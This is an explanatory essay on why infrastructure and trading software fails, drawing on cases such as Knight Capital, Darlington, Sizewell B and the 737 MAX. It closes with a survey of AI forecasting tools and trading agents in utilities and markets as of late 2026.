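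In 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. In a 2000 book about the shootdown, Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisational researcher, described a related process that he called practical drift. During three quiet years, each unit involved had adapted the written procedures to its own work. When the units suddenly had to act together, each assumed the others were still following the original rules. This resembles an untested interaction between parts of a system, except that the parts are groups of people.

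The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal in one of its boosters failed. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found that NASA had followed its decision procedure consistently, although she had expected to find managers who broke rules to meet a schedule. Engineers would see damage to the seals after a flight, review it, make a repair that seemed to work and accept the remaining risk. In a process called the normalisation of deviance, they judged new damage against the damage they had already accepted, and so came to accept worse damage without anyone deciding to lower the standard. NASA came to accept foam breaking off the fuel tank in a similar way before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. Unlike Perrow, Vaughan concluded that both accidents might have been prevented,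 because their origins were "patterned and systemic".

Drift fits DSC, which skipped a four-month test because a change was small, and Citigroup, which loosened a limit during the pandemic and didn't review it for two years. It doesn't fit the manufacturers whose controllers failed CERN's tests, because they had apparently never run such tests and so had no earlier standard to drift from.

### Incentives

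Economists offer an explanation for those manufacturers' behavior. In *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), Anderson and Moore argued that systems are especially likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer the consequences. Their best-known example is cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was trying to cheat, while British banks could generally refuse by insisting that their system was secure. British banks spent more on security but still suffered more fraud, because their staff knew that customers' complaints wouldn't be taken seriously and became careless.

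Even a conscientious manufacturer has trouble selling security if buyers can't recognise it. Anderson and Moore use the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers can't tell them apart, so they will pay at most the average of $1,500. At that price nobody sells a good car, so only bad ones remain and the price falls towards $1,000. Software buyers have the same problem, so manufacturers get little reward for expensive testing. Manufacturers have also avoided liability for most of the damage their products cause. Anderson and Moore wrote that under these conditions "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is often perfectly rational.

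The controller manufacturers likewise told CERN that there was no market demand for security. The certified products in the OT:ICEFALL study had trivial flaws like the rest, so buyers could not rely on certificates to tell good products from bad. Anderson and Fuloria suggest one reason in *Security Economics and Critical National Infrastructure* (2009). Under Common Criteria, a widely used certification scheme, commercial laboratories compete for the manufacturer's business at the lower levels of assurance, so the manufacturer can choose the most lenient one. In *Certification and Evaluation*, they warned that certification of control systems could become "security theatre".

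But the buyer of a control system is often a large energy company that would lose a great deal if its plant blew up. Anderson and Fuloria used an example to explain why such companies could not simply be left to protect themselves. Losing one refinery might cost its owner $1 billion, half in damage and half in lost profits. If attackers destroyed six at once, fuel shortages might cost society tens or even hundreds of billions. Each owner will pay to prevent its own $1 billion loss, but nobody will pay to prevent the shortages. The data centres that disconnected in Virginia had a similar incentive, since their settings protected their own computers and left the grid operator to deal with the result.

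Regulation can correct such incentives, but companies may respond in unwelcome ways. After American regulators approved security standards for important power plants, some plant managers removed the equipment that let their plants restart without outside power, because having it made a plant subject to the standards. The grid needs plants that can restart this way to recover from a large blackout. Some transmission companies disconnected their equipment from the internet-style networks covered by the standards but kept vulnerable dial-up lines, which were exempt.

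### Divided responsibility

A test can also be missed because each firm thinks another is responsible for it. Anderson and Fuloria describe projects in which ABB is the main contractor and buys subsystems from Honeywell and GE, and others in which Honeywell leads and ABB and GE supply the subsystems. Many smaller firms provide the sensors. The customer is then tied to the main supplier for at least 25 years. No firm leads enough projects to impose a standard on the rest, as a dominant company might in mobile phones.

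New connections can appear at any point in this chain. Anderson and Fuloria mention transformers whose manufacturer had included Bluetooth and a web server so that an engineer could take readings without getting out of the truck in the rain. This gave the utility's security staff another connection to find.

If this explanation is right, tests should be missing at the points where one firm hands over to another. This happened at Bayview, where the relief valve passed from the manufacturer to Olympic's mechanic without anyone testing the complete valve under pressure. The explanation is less useful where one firm controlled everything, as at Knight, which wrote, installed and operated its own router.

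### Operators out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator usually has to watch the computer and take over when it goes wrong, and automation makes both tasks harder.

Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct repeatedly. This skill fades without use, so someone who has watched a computer run the process for years may control it like a beginner when the computer fails. The failure is also likely to require unusual actions. An operator who takes over suddenly doesn't know what the process has been doing, whereas manual operators sometimes arrived up to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for it. Bainbridge noted that plants were still relying on people who had once run them by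 hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

Watching is no easier, because experiments had shown that even motivated people cannot keep looking for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's alarm system failed and nobody there noticed for well over an hour. The computer can also hide a problem by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most reliable automation may need the most operator training, because it gives people the least practice.

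This explains why some failures grew so large, but it explains little about why tests were skipped. It also fits some cases better than others. At Bellingham, the controller knew he needed to start another pump, but the computer didn't carry out the command. In Aliquippa, staff ran the pumping station by hand after the attack, so some utilities still have that skill.

### Knight, Bellingham and the modems

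Many accidents fit several of these explanations. Knight, Bellingham and the undocumented modems are more useful because each contradicts at least one of them.

| Explanation | What investigators should find | Would known tests have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Small faults that combined in a way nobody foresaw | Little |
| Drift | Neglected checks and a long period without trouble | Yes, if people had kept doing them |
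| Incentives | A skipped test whose cost fell on someone else | Yes, if the firm had to bear the loss |
| Divided responsibility | A missing test where one firm handed over to another | Yes, if one firm had been responsible |
| Lost skill | A manageable fault that staff could not handle | Practice would have helped more |

Incentives don't easily explain Knight's failure, because the loss of more than $460 million fell mainly on Knight itself, which merged with a competitor the following year. If testing the old Power Peg code had cost $10,000, it would have been worthwhile even if it reduced the chance of that loss by only one in 46,000. But apparently nobody saw a connection between moving a counter and a function that had been out of use for two years. Complexity explains why the reused flag and the missed server were hard to diagnose that morning, but a single test order at any time after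 2005 would have exposed Power Peg's fault.

Rasmussen's version of drift fits Knight best, because the missing test had no visible effect for seven years while other protections remained weak. Vaughan's version applies only if there were repeated warnings that people examined and accepted. The 97 e-mails might have been such warnings if similar ones had arrived on ordinary days, but the SEC's order doesn't mention any such e-mails.

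At Bellingham the valve's repeated closures were warnings of this kind, and Olympic came to regard them as normal. The company was less careful than NASA, which at least reviewed the damage to its seals after each flight. The accident also gives Perrow's theory some support, since the rupture required a slow computer, a closed valve and a damaged pipe, and investigators could not make the computer fail again. Testing the database records might therefore have achieved nothing. But digging up the pipe or testing the relief valve under pressure would probably have prevented the rupture, and neither required anyone to foresee how the faults would combine.

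Neither complexity nor drift explains the modems. Anyone who knew about a modem could have predicted that strangers might reach the controller through it, and nobody had to abandon an earlier standard to install one. The installer avoided driving to the pumping station, while the utility and its customers bore the risk. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) described the same arrangement on a larger scale, with infrastructure companies connecting control systems to the internet to cut costs while society bore most of the risk. Divided responsibility explains why the utility, which had no record of the modem, didn't fix the problem. This case is weaker evidence than the other two, because CISA warned only that such modems may exist and nobody has counted them.

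### Hindsight and the choice of cases

All of this depends on reports by people who already knew the outcome. Allspaw, an engineer who worked on large websites, argued in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the SEC's order cannot explain what happened at Knight. American trading has no independent accident investigator like the NTSB, and the SEC's job was to compare Knight's conduct with SEC rules, so the order lists what Knight failed to do. Allspaw objected that such a list describes events that never took place and leaves out why people's actions made sense to them at the time.

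Several of his examples are persuasive. The rule required "reasonably designed" controls, but people tend to judge what was reasonable by the result, and Knight's controls would have passed as reasonable the day before the failure. Readers might also judge the same decisions less harshly if Knight had lost only $1,000. Many engineers receive automatic messages all day and ignore most of them, which makes the 97 unread e-mails less damning than they sound. Rasmussen had similarly argued that because people rarely follow rules to the letter, investigators can nearly always find someone who broke one.

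In a comment on the article, the safety researcher Richard Cook went further and said he considered an objective account impossible, because experiments show that people remain biased by an outcome even after a warning about the bias. Investigators also tend to list only causes that somebody could change, so reports on plane crashes don't list gravity as a cause. Another commenter defended the SEC, which had required an independent check on orders two years before the accident. Allspaw replied that the rule let firms decide which limits were appropriate.

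The commenter seems right about the missing limit, because that requirement did not depend on hindsight. Allspaw's criticism applies more strongly to the retest in 2005, because Knight's programmers must have had hundreds of other things to test and the order doesn't explain how they chose. The best protection against hindsight is evidence from before the accident, such as the market access rule, Olympic's records of the valve closing, or the official warnings of 1997 and 2004.

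Studying only failures causes a different error. If nine in ten brokers leave retired code untested, about nine in ten trading accidents will happen at firms with untested retired code, even if the code is harmless. Allspaw cites the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who wrote that departures from procedure may be about as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. This error is a particular problem for theories of drift, because an investigator will probably find drift in the history of any large organisation.

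Some researchers have instead studied organisations with good safety records, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and attributed those records to habits such as learning from near misses. Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations had unusually simple or well-separated systems, and that carriers in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. They recommend comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period, but nobody has the figures to do this for control software.

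### Evidence from military software

One study outside civil infrastructure avoids some of these problems. In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) compared three American military accidents with one success and asked whether complexity, the operating unit's habits or the military's way of buying software explained them best. The military usually fixed the requirements first and let the people who would use the software try it only near the end, when it was too late or too expensive to change the design.

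In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, after its crew reported that the climbing plane was descending. The ship's display showed the plane's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so the crew had to compare successive readings. In the 1970s an engineer at the contractor had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. Congressional auditors were already examining how the Navy tested the system, and they finished their interviews four months before the accident, so hindsight could not have affected what people told them. They found many limitations, and crews in the tests could often guess when and from where a threat would come.

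The Patriot air defence system attacked or targeted friendly aircraft three times in Iraq in 2003. In one incident, radars working close together produced false missile tracks. Developers would have found this interaction hard to predict, as Perrow's theory suggests, but operational tests had already shown that the system could mistake aircraft for missiles. In 2017 the destroyer John S. McCain hit a tanker, partly because its touch-screen controls were confusing, and ten sailors died. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment, and when it later surveyed crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

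The successful project was the software that scheduled flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Its developers had worked closely with users from the start. When the number of flights overloaded the program, they repaired it within 12 hours, testing the changes on a separate copy first. One 17-day operation can't establish that the approach is safe in general.

Ding's cases count against the idea that complexity makes most such accidents unforeseeable, but they only partly support the claim about skipped tests, because the military had run the test that exposed the Patriot's fault and did not correct it. During the 1991 Gulf War, engineers had a repair ready for a timing error in an earlier Patriot. They gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the system for long without restarting it, and 28 soldiers died when the system failed to intercept a missile. A utility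 that tests its control software only after it has bought the equipment and trained the staff could easily end up with a similar list of known faults and no practical way to fix them.

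## Nuclear and aviation software, where testing was required

A nuclear regulator can refuse to let a plant start if it has known faults. Around 1990, regulators in Canada and Britain used this power over the software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. Aviation regulators have a similar power over new aircraft. If skipped tests explain the software failures in other industries, nuclear and aviation software should have had fewer failures.

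### Darlington

Ontario Hydro's Darlington station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two separate shutdown systems. One drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. For the first time in Canada, software alone determined when to trigger them. The programs were small. The first system's program had about 2,500 executable lines and about 20,000 lines of comments.

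*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) draws on interviews with both sides of the dispute between Ontario Hydro and its regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board. In 1982 the board had no objection in principle to computers. Its later audits found that programmers had started coding before the specification was issued, and that Ontario Hydro did not always follow its own development plan. In 1987 the board hired David Parnas, a computer scientist known for his doubts about software in critical systems. He found the documentation too poor for anyone to judge whether the program was correct, and recommended a rewrite. Ontario Hydro refused because it had tested the software extensively without finding a safety problem, and thought a rewrite might introduce new errors. In January 1989 Parnas proposed a mathematical inspection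 of the existing code instead.

Asmis's *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* explains why the board did not think testing was enough. If a reactor's containment building passes a test at 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers can expect it to hold at every lower pressure. But a program may handle two nearly identical inputs correctly and fail on one that lies between them.

Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe the inspection:

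1. Engineers wrote down the required behaviour as mathematical tables.
2. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code. For each subprogram they wrote a table that gave the outputs directly in terms of the inputs and left out the steps in between.
3. Another team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every difference.
4. Ontario Hydro and the software's developer presented the results to the regulator.

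For the water tank's pump, the comparison might look like this:

| Current from the sensor | Pump, according to the requirements | Pump, according to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6 milliamps | Off, with an alarm | On |
| 3.6 to 9.33 | On | On |
| 9.33 to 17.33 | No change | No change |
| Above 17.33 | Off | Off |

The first row specifies what the pump does when a digger cuts the sensor cable and the current drops to zero. A tester would find this error only by thinking of the cable, but a table has to cover every possible current, so its author has to decide what the pump should do at zero. A consultant who checked the proofs for the board told Craigen and colleagues that having to make such decisions meant the specification took more work to write, but that the result was much easier to understand than the earlier version.

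The teams did nearly all of this by hand, with spreadsheets. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, Kelly, a retired member of the project, recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. The board issued a low-power licence in November 1989 and a full-power licence in February 1990.

Parnas said the inspection found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Slides from the University of Limerick (2005) mention 218 discrepancies found at a nuclear plant, presumably Darlington, after six years of careful testing. Most were apparently harmless, since Ontario Hydro changed the code only in the few cases where safety was at stake. Its staff still thought the software had been good enough before the inspection. Kelly goes further and says the inspection did not increase safety and ignored real issues such as timing and the compiler (the program that translates the code for the machine).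 The inspection found faults that testing had missed, but nobody has shown that any of them would have prevented a shutdown.

The cost of the inspection is also in dispute. Craigen and colleagues report 35 person-years of work and about C$4 million of the C$16 million spent on the shutdown computers. Kelly's figure is over $18 million, which assumes 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. The project's managers remembered at most half that many people at its peak, so the lower figure is probably closer. The delay cost far more than the inspection, and far more than the C$1 million Ontario Hydro had originally expected computers to save. Each month added C$20 million in interest, and estimates of the delay run from two months to a year, or C$40 million to C$240 million. Parnas pointed out that vibration and faulty bearings also held up the station.

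When the board granted the full-power licence, it told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software, which it considered too hard to maintain. The licence allowed no changes to the existing software until the redesign. For the new version, the engineers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which made each comparison smaller. The regulator examined only part of the finished program, and chose that part after the developers had finished so that they couldn't prepare for it. Lawford and Wassyng complain that people still cite the cost of the first inspection as a reason to dismiss the method.

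### Sizewell B

The protection software for Sizewell B, a reactor in Suffolk, was much larger, at about 100,000 lines. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, quotes a minister's assurance that nobody could load fuel until the nuclear inspectorate had approved the safety case. The safety case was the documented argument that the protection system was safe enough.

According to *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* (Welbourne), the inspectorate had learned from Canada's experience. Reviewers read the documents and the code, traced the requirements through to the program, and checked that the version installed in the machine matched the one they had read. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes another check, which used a tool called MALPAS to analyse the code without running it.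 The whole effort took about 250 person-years.

Engineers also ran the system through simulated accidents chosen at random. Each test took about five minutes on average, according to *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, the report of a British study group (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998). It takes 4,600 tests without a failure, or 16 days of continuous running, to show with 99% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. Showing that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000, with the same confidence, takes 160 days.

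The safety case allowed the software to fail in up to one in 1,000 emergencies, because a separate system of hardwired circuits could also shut the reactor down. That system was allowed to fail in no more than one in 10,000. Welbourne notes that some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can happen up to ten times a year. At that rate, the software alone could miss such a fault once a century. If the two systems fail independently, both would miss it only once in a million years.

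In January 1993 the British Computer Society called it "unsatisfactory" for safety at Sizewell to depend on every item in a program of 100,000 lines, and suggested upgrading the hardwired system. The operator replied that its safety case did not need the software to work perfectly (Wilkie, 1993, *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell*). This was a good answer for common faults, but Hansard (1989) shows that the planned hardwired system did not cover the rarest ones, so only the software protected against them. The risk can still be low. If an accident happens once in 10,000 years and the software misses one in 1,000, an unprotected accident happens once in 10 million years.

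France claimed higher reliability for similar equipment. Welbourne understood that the French reactor protection software, about 40,000 lines long, was credited with failing in only one of every 10,000 emergencies. The reliability a reactor owner claims therefore depends partly on what the regulator will accept.

### DO-178C

Aviation regulators in America and Europe accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that an airliner's software is fit to fly. RTCA, an American standards body, published it in 2011 with its European counterpart. The manufacturer works out what would happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which determines how much evidence the manufacturer has to produce.

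| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | How much of the code tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result |
| B | Hazardous, with possible deaths | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major, with a heavier workload or possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
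| E | None | 0 | None |

Suppose a program starts a town's water pump if the water is low and either the mains or a generator is working. At level C, one test that starts the pump is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the pump stays off. A program that mistakenly ignores the generator could pass both tests. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes four of the eight possible combinations. One of the four has low water, no mains and a working generator, so it exposes the mistake. Even level C would have required AT&T's testers to run the misplaced statement that brought down its network in 1990.

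DO-178C doesn't require a failure rate for the software, since no practical amount of testing could demonstrate a rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. The amount of testing it requires depends on the manufacturer's assessment of what a failure could do. If that assessment is too optimistic, the testers can meet every objective and still test too little.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, which tended to push its nose up at steep angles. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two vanes that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

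In the first design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed a second signal, from an acceleration sensor, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the third most serious category, because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the need for the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, but kept the "major" rating.

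On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading made MCAS push down the nose of a Lion Air 737 MAX more than 20 times. The crew countered it repeatedly before losing control, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but did not simulate a broken vane. A broken vane also shakes the control column and sets off speed and altitude warnings, so the test pilots faced a much simpler problem than the crews of the two flights. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) describes an earlier simulator session, in 2012, in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an e-mail whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a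 single vane.

The extended MCAS had an untested role. Boeing flew it with working sensors, and it did what its specification required, but nobody tested whether a crew could cope when it acted on a false reading. The engineer's question nearly described that test three years before the first crash, and Boeing had the simulators to run it, so this judgement doesn't depend on hindsight. A "catastrophic" rating would also have forced a redesign, because certification practice doesn't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

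The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. The House committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about MCAS from the agency. In 1998, Littlewood and colleagues had suggested that Britain consider an earlier version of the FAA's system of delegation when reviewing how it assessed nuclear software. Delegation gives a regulator access to experts it couldn't afford to employ, but the experts' employer wants the aircraft approved.

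The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. MCAS now compares readings from both angle-of-attack vanes, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

### Electricity and water

Outside nuclear power and aviation, American companies that run the high-voltage grid have had to follow NERC's security standards for more than 15 years. In 2019, NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations. At the most important control centres, the standards require a test before any significant change to a computer's configuration. But the test only has to show that the security controls still work, so a program could pass it and still open the wrong breaker.

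Water utilities have had no comparable national standard. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check the cybersecurity of control equipment during their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, with support from two water industry associations. They argued that the agency had created a new obligation without following the rulemaking procedure, and that small towns would have to pay for it. A federal appeals court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. About six weeks later an Iranian group broke into the controller at Aliquippa. The inspections took place only every few years, so they might not have reached Aliquippa in time anyway.

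A 2018 law still required larger water systems to assess their own risks. In 2024 the EPA said that over 70% of the systems it had recently inspected, which may not have been typical, were violating basic parts of that law.

No published study seems to show that the stricter regime led to fewer failures. The attacks of July 2026 hit many water utilities, but nobody has counted attacks on electricity companies in the same way. Utilities in the two sectors also differ in size as well as regulation. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, mostly small, while the companies under NERC's standards are usually large enough to employ security staff. Europe's falling share of exposed devices might be a result of regulation, but nobody has separated the effect of the rules from other causes. It would be fairer to compare water utilities of similar size in states with and without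 their own cybersecurity rules.

### What strictness costs

According to Craigen and colleagues, some managers after Darlington put off replacing old hardware with computers, even where the change made technical and economic sense, because they could not predict what approval would cost. Welbourne advised some caution about computer-based protection for the same reason.

Keeping the old equipment can be more dangerous than replacing it with computers. By 1991, the computers that helped decide when to shut down Canadian reactors had run for 288 computer-years. Littlewood and colleagues report that every computer failure was safe, meaning it made an unnecessary shutdown more likely. In the conventional parts of the same systems, about one failure in four could have prevented a needed shutdown. Most of this experience must have come from stations that were older than Darlington and had not used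 Parnas's tables to inspect their software. That counts against the idea that only such an inspection could make the software safe.

Strict approval also favours suppliers whose products have already passed. Welbourne thought computers would have an advantage where a plant could reuse software that a regulator had accepted, and expected ordinary commercial products to be hard to justify. The checking can also come to depend on one firm. Britain is using MALPAS again for the Hinkley Point C reactors, and Modern Power Systems' *Atkins to verify Hinkley Point C protection software* reports that the engineering company Atkins has exclusive rights to use it. The competition these industries have lost is hard to measure because nobody counts the suppliers that never applied.

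Companies may also try to stay out of the strict category. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft. The power station managers who removed their restart equipment to avoid NERC's standards had a similar motive.

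### What so few cases can support

Even a perfect record at one of these reactors would be weak evidence of a low software failure rate. Suppose a reactor needs an emergency shutdown twice a year and the software responds correctly every time. After 30 years, those 60 successes rule out a failure rate above about one in 20, but they do not establish the rate of one in 1,000 that Sizewell B's safety case needed.

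Some software that no regulator had approved was also reliable. Littlewood and colleagues cite a two-year study of the American telephone network in the 1990s, after the outages of 1990 and 1991. The network was available more than 99.999% of the time, and software errors caused only 2% of the downtime. Telephone companies had to report large outages, but no regulator inspected their programs before they went into use. The companies also had strong commercial reasons to keep calls connected.

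Darlington shows that a different kind of check can find faults that remain after years of testing, and the 737 MAX shows that a strict regime can miss a fatal one. These few cases can't show how often either happens, or whether the same methods would suit other infrastructure. The two nuclear systems each had a single task, and shutting down was nearly always the safe choice, which isn't true of a town's water pump. There are also far more pumps than reactors. At 35 person-years each, inspecting the control software of 50,000 water systems would take 1.75 million person-years. Inspecting only the software that many PLCs share would take much less work, but it would leave out the program that each town's own engineer or contractor wrote.

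## AI agents already at work in infrastructure and markets

As of late 2026, most of the AI that utilities have publicly described makes forecasts, inspects equipment or recommends work, and people decide what to do with the results. AI agents have gone further in retail trading, where some customers let them place orders. Agents are hard to count in either industry because surveys and regulators often use "AI" for everything from demand-forecasting software to language models that can operate other software.

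### Forecasts, repairs and grid studies

*Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. On the scale from advice to closed-loop control, both uses are advice. If a program ranks a transformer as likely to fail, a crew still inspects it. A wrong ranking wastes a trip or leaves a fault undiscovered for longer.

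According to Wilden, uneven results and results that nobody can audit are holding back wider use. One expert thought that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. This is tolerable for a forecast, which someone can compare with the next day's demand, but it would be a serious problem after an accident. The investigators of the 2003 blackout relied on knowing what each computer had done and when.

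On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The order opened an inquiry, not the audit described in the article's headline. The utilities must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with common governance frameworks, but this comparison won't show whether anyone tested a particular program for its job.

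The New York uses that Utility Dive describes are mostly advisory too. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping, and to find equipment problems early. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data and plan vegetation trimming. National Grid has a system called GridCARE that helps free up grid capacity for large customers. The commission defines AI as any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-set goals, so the inventories will probably include many programs that are not agents. The inventories would be most useful if they recorded which systems can act without a person's approval.

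The federal government is paying for more ambitious tools. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding AI to manage grid operations, support operators in real time and speed up interconnection studies. In these studies, engineers calculate whether a new power plant or data centre would overload the lines around it. The Texas grid operator ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for this kind of planning, according to Walton (2026), in *Machine Learning Curves*.

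AI is fairly safe to use for interconnection studies, because engineers can check its answer with a conventional simulation before anything connects to the grid. Using it to advise operators in real time is riskier, even if an operator still has to carry out the action. Suppose a line is overloading and the program recommends opening a breaker. An operator with a minute to decide can't repeat the calculation. One who has seen 200 good recommendations will probably accept the next, so the program is in effect choosing the action, though its formal role is only to advise.

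### How close AI is to the controls

AI in the broad sense already runs on some PLCs. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the agency wrote with partners in six other countries, lists typical uses at each level of an industrial network. Some newer PLCs run small predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. In SCADA systems, similar models check for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Language models typically run on the business network, sometimes using data exported from the plant.

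The small models in PLCs are more like the tank's depth formula than like an agent. They take a fixed set of readings and return a number or a category, so a tester can feed them known readings and check the results, which is much harder with an agent.

Robert Lee, chief executive of the security company Dragos, believes that AI is moving from supporting roles into the control loop. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (2026), he writes that some companies are exploring agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He adds that pressure from boards and investors is reducing both the time for testing and the scrutiny of new suppliers. Lee has a commercial interest in the warning because Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, but he also hears from many plant owners.

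Lee names no company, and neither his article nor CISA's guidance describes a case of a language-model agent directly controlling a pump, breaker or other physical equipment. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because a company testing such an agent would have little reason to announce it, and Lee says many plants collect too little data to work out what caused an incident.

A utility could also acquire AI without deciding to. According to CISA, some control devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. If the town replaces its old PLC with one of these, it could gain a prediction program and an outside connection that nobody asked for, much as installers left undocumented modems in pumping stations. CISA advises buyers to write contracts that require the supplier to list the AI features, let the owner switch them off, and say whether the device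 can run without a constant connection.

### Three figures about markets

The best evidence that AI agents already trade comes from the retail broker Robinhood, which had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026). This is the company's own count of accounts, so it doesn't show how many of the agents trade regularly or how much money they control. But an agent that picks a share and sends the order goes beyond giving advice and does the work of both the trader and the trading algorithm.

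The number of accounts matters because similar agents may react to the same news in the same way. Suppose a tenth of the 150,000 accounts each hold $2,000 of shares in one small company, and a false report of fraud makes all their agents sell. Together they send $30 million of sell orders within minutes. The market access rule requires brokers to run automatic checks before orders reach an exchange, but those checks look for orders that are too large or mispriced, and a $2,000 sale is neither. This would be an untested interaction, like the one in Virginia when the data centres all disconnected after the same dip in voltage.

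A second widely quoted figure is that 72% of American banks have no "kill switch" for AI. Wang and Saxena attribute it to a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks. They describe these banks as lacking AI-model kill switches "or failure-reporting protocols", so a bank that can stop its models but has no procedure for reporting failures might count towards the 72%. The models could also be ordinary ones, such as programs that score loan applications. So the survey doesn't show that 72% of banks run agents they cannot stop. The other 28% may not be safe either. In 2012, Knight Capital had an automatic shutdown for one trading group, but not for the router that lost $460 million.

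The Bank of England's warning about AI agents, usually quoted from a June 2026 speech, followed months of work on AI risks. According to the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee expected these risks to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms carried out plans to use more advanced AI, and asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. In April the Bank told Parliament that it was already running simulations, which would look at herding among other things, and denied taking a "wait-and-see" approach (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026)).

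Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, gave the speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June. The Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were enough, but Seers (2026) quotes her as saying that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that firms could not realistically have a person involved in every action an agent takes. According to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026), she was concerned that agents trained in similar ways on similar data could all respond identically to a shock and "amplify volatility in stress". She proposed no specific rules.

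Breeden was describing a possibility, and none of these reports mentions a crash caused by AI agents. Portfolio insurance in 1987 is still a reasonable precedent, although people had to telephone the orders then, which slowed the selling.

Banking Exchange's *Bank of England warns AI agents could need new rules* cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI. Many of these uses are in lower-risk areas, so the figure is weak evidence of how widely agents are used in trading. In June, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about herding and correlated decisions by AI agents in trading, according to Wang and Saxena.

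| Use in late 2026 | Kind of AI | Who or what acts | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecasts and maintenance priorities | Mostly predictive models | Utility staff | Advice |
| Interconnection studies | Machine learning | Engineers | Advice |
| Real-time support for grid operators | Tools in development | Operator | Advice, often with little time to check it |
| Load balancing in some PLCs | Small predictive models | PLC | Can be closed-loop control |
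| Retail trading accounts | AI agents | Agent | Closed-loop control |
| Pumps and breakers | Language-model agents | – | No documented case in these sources |

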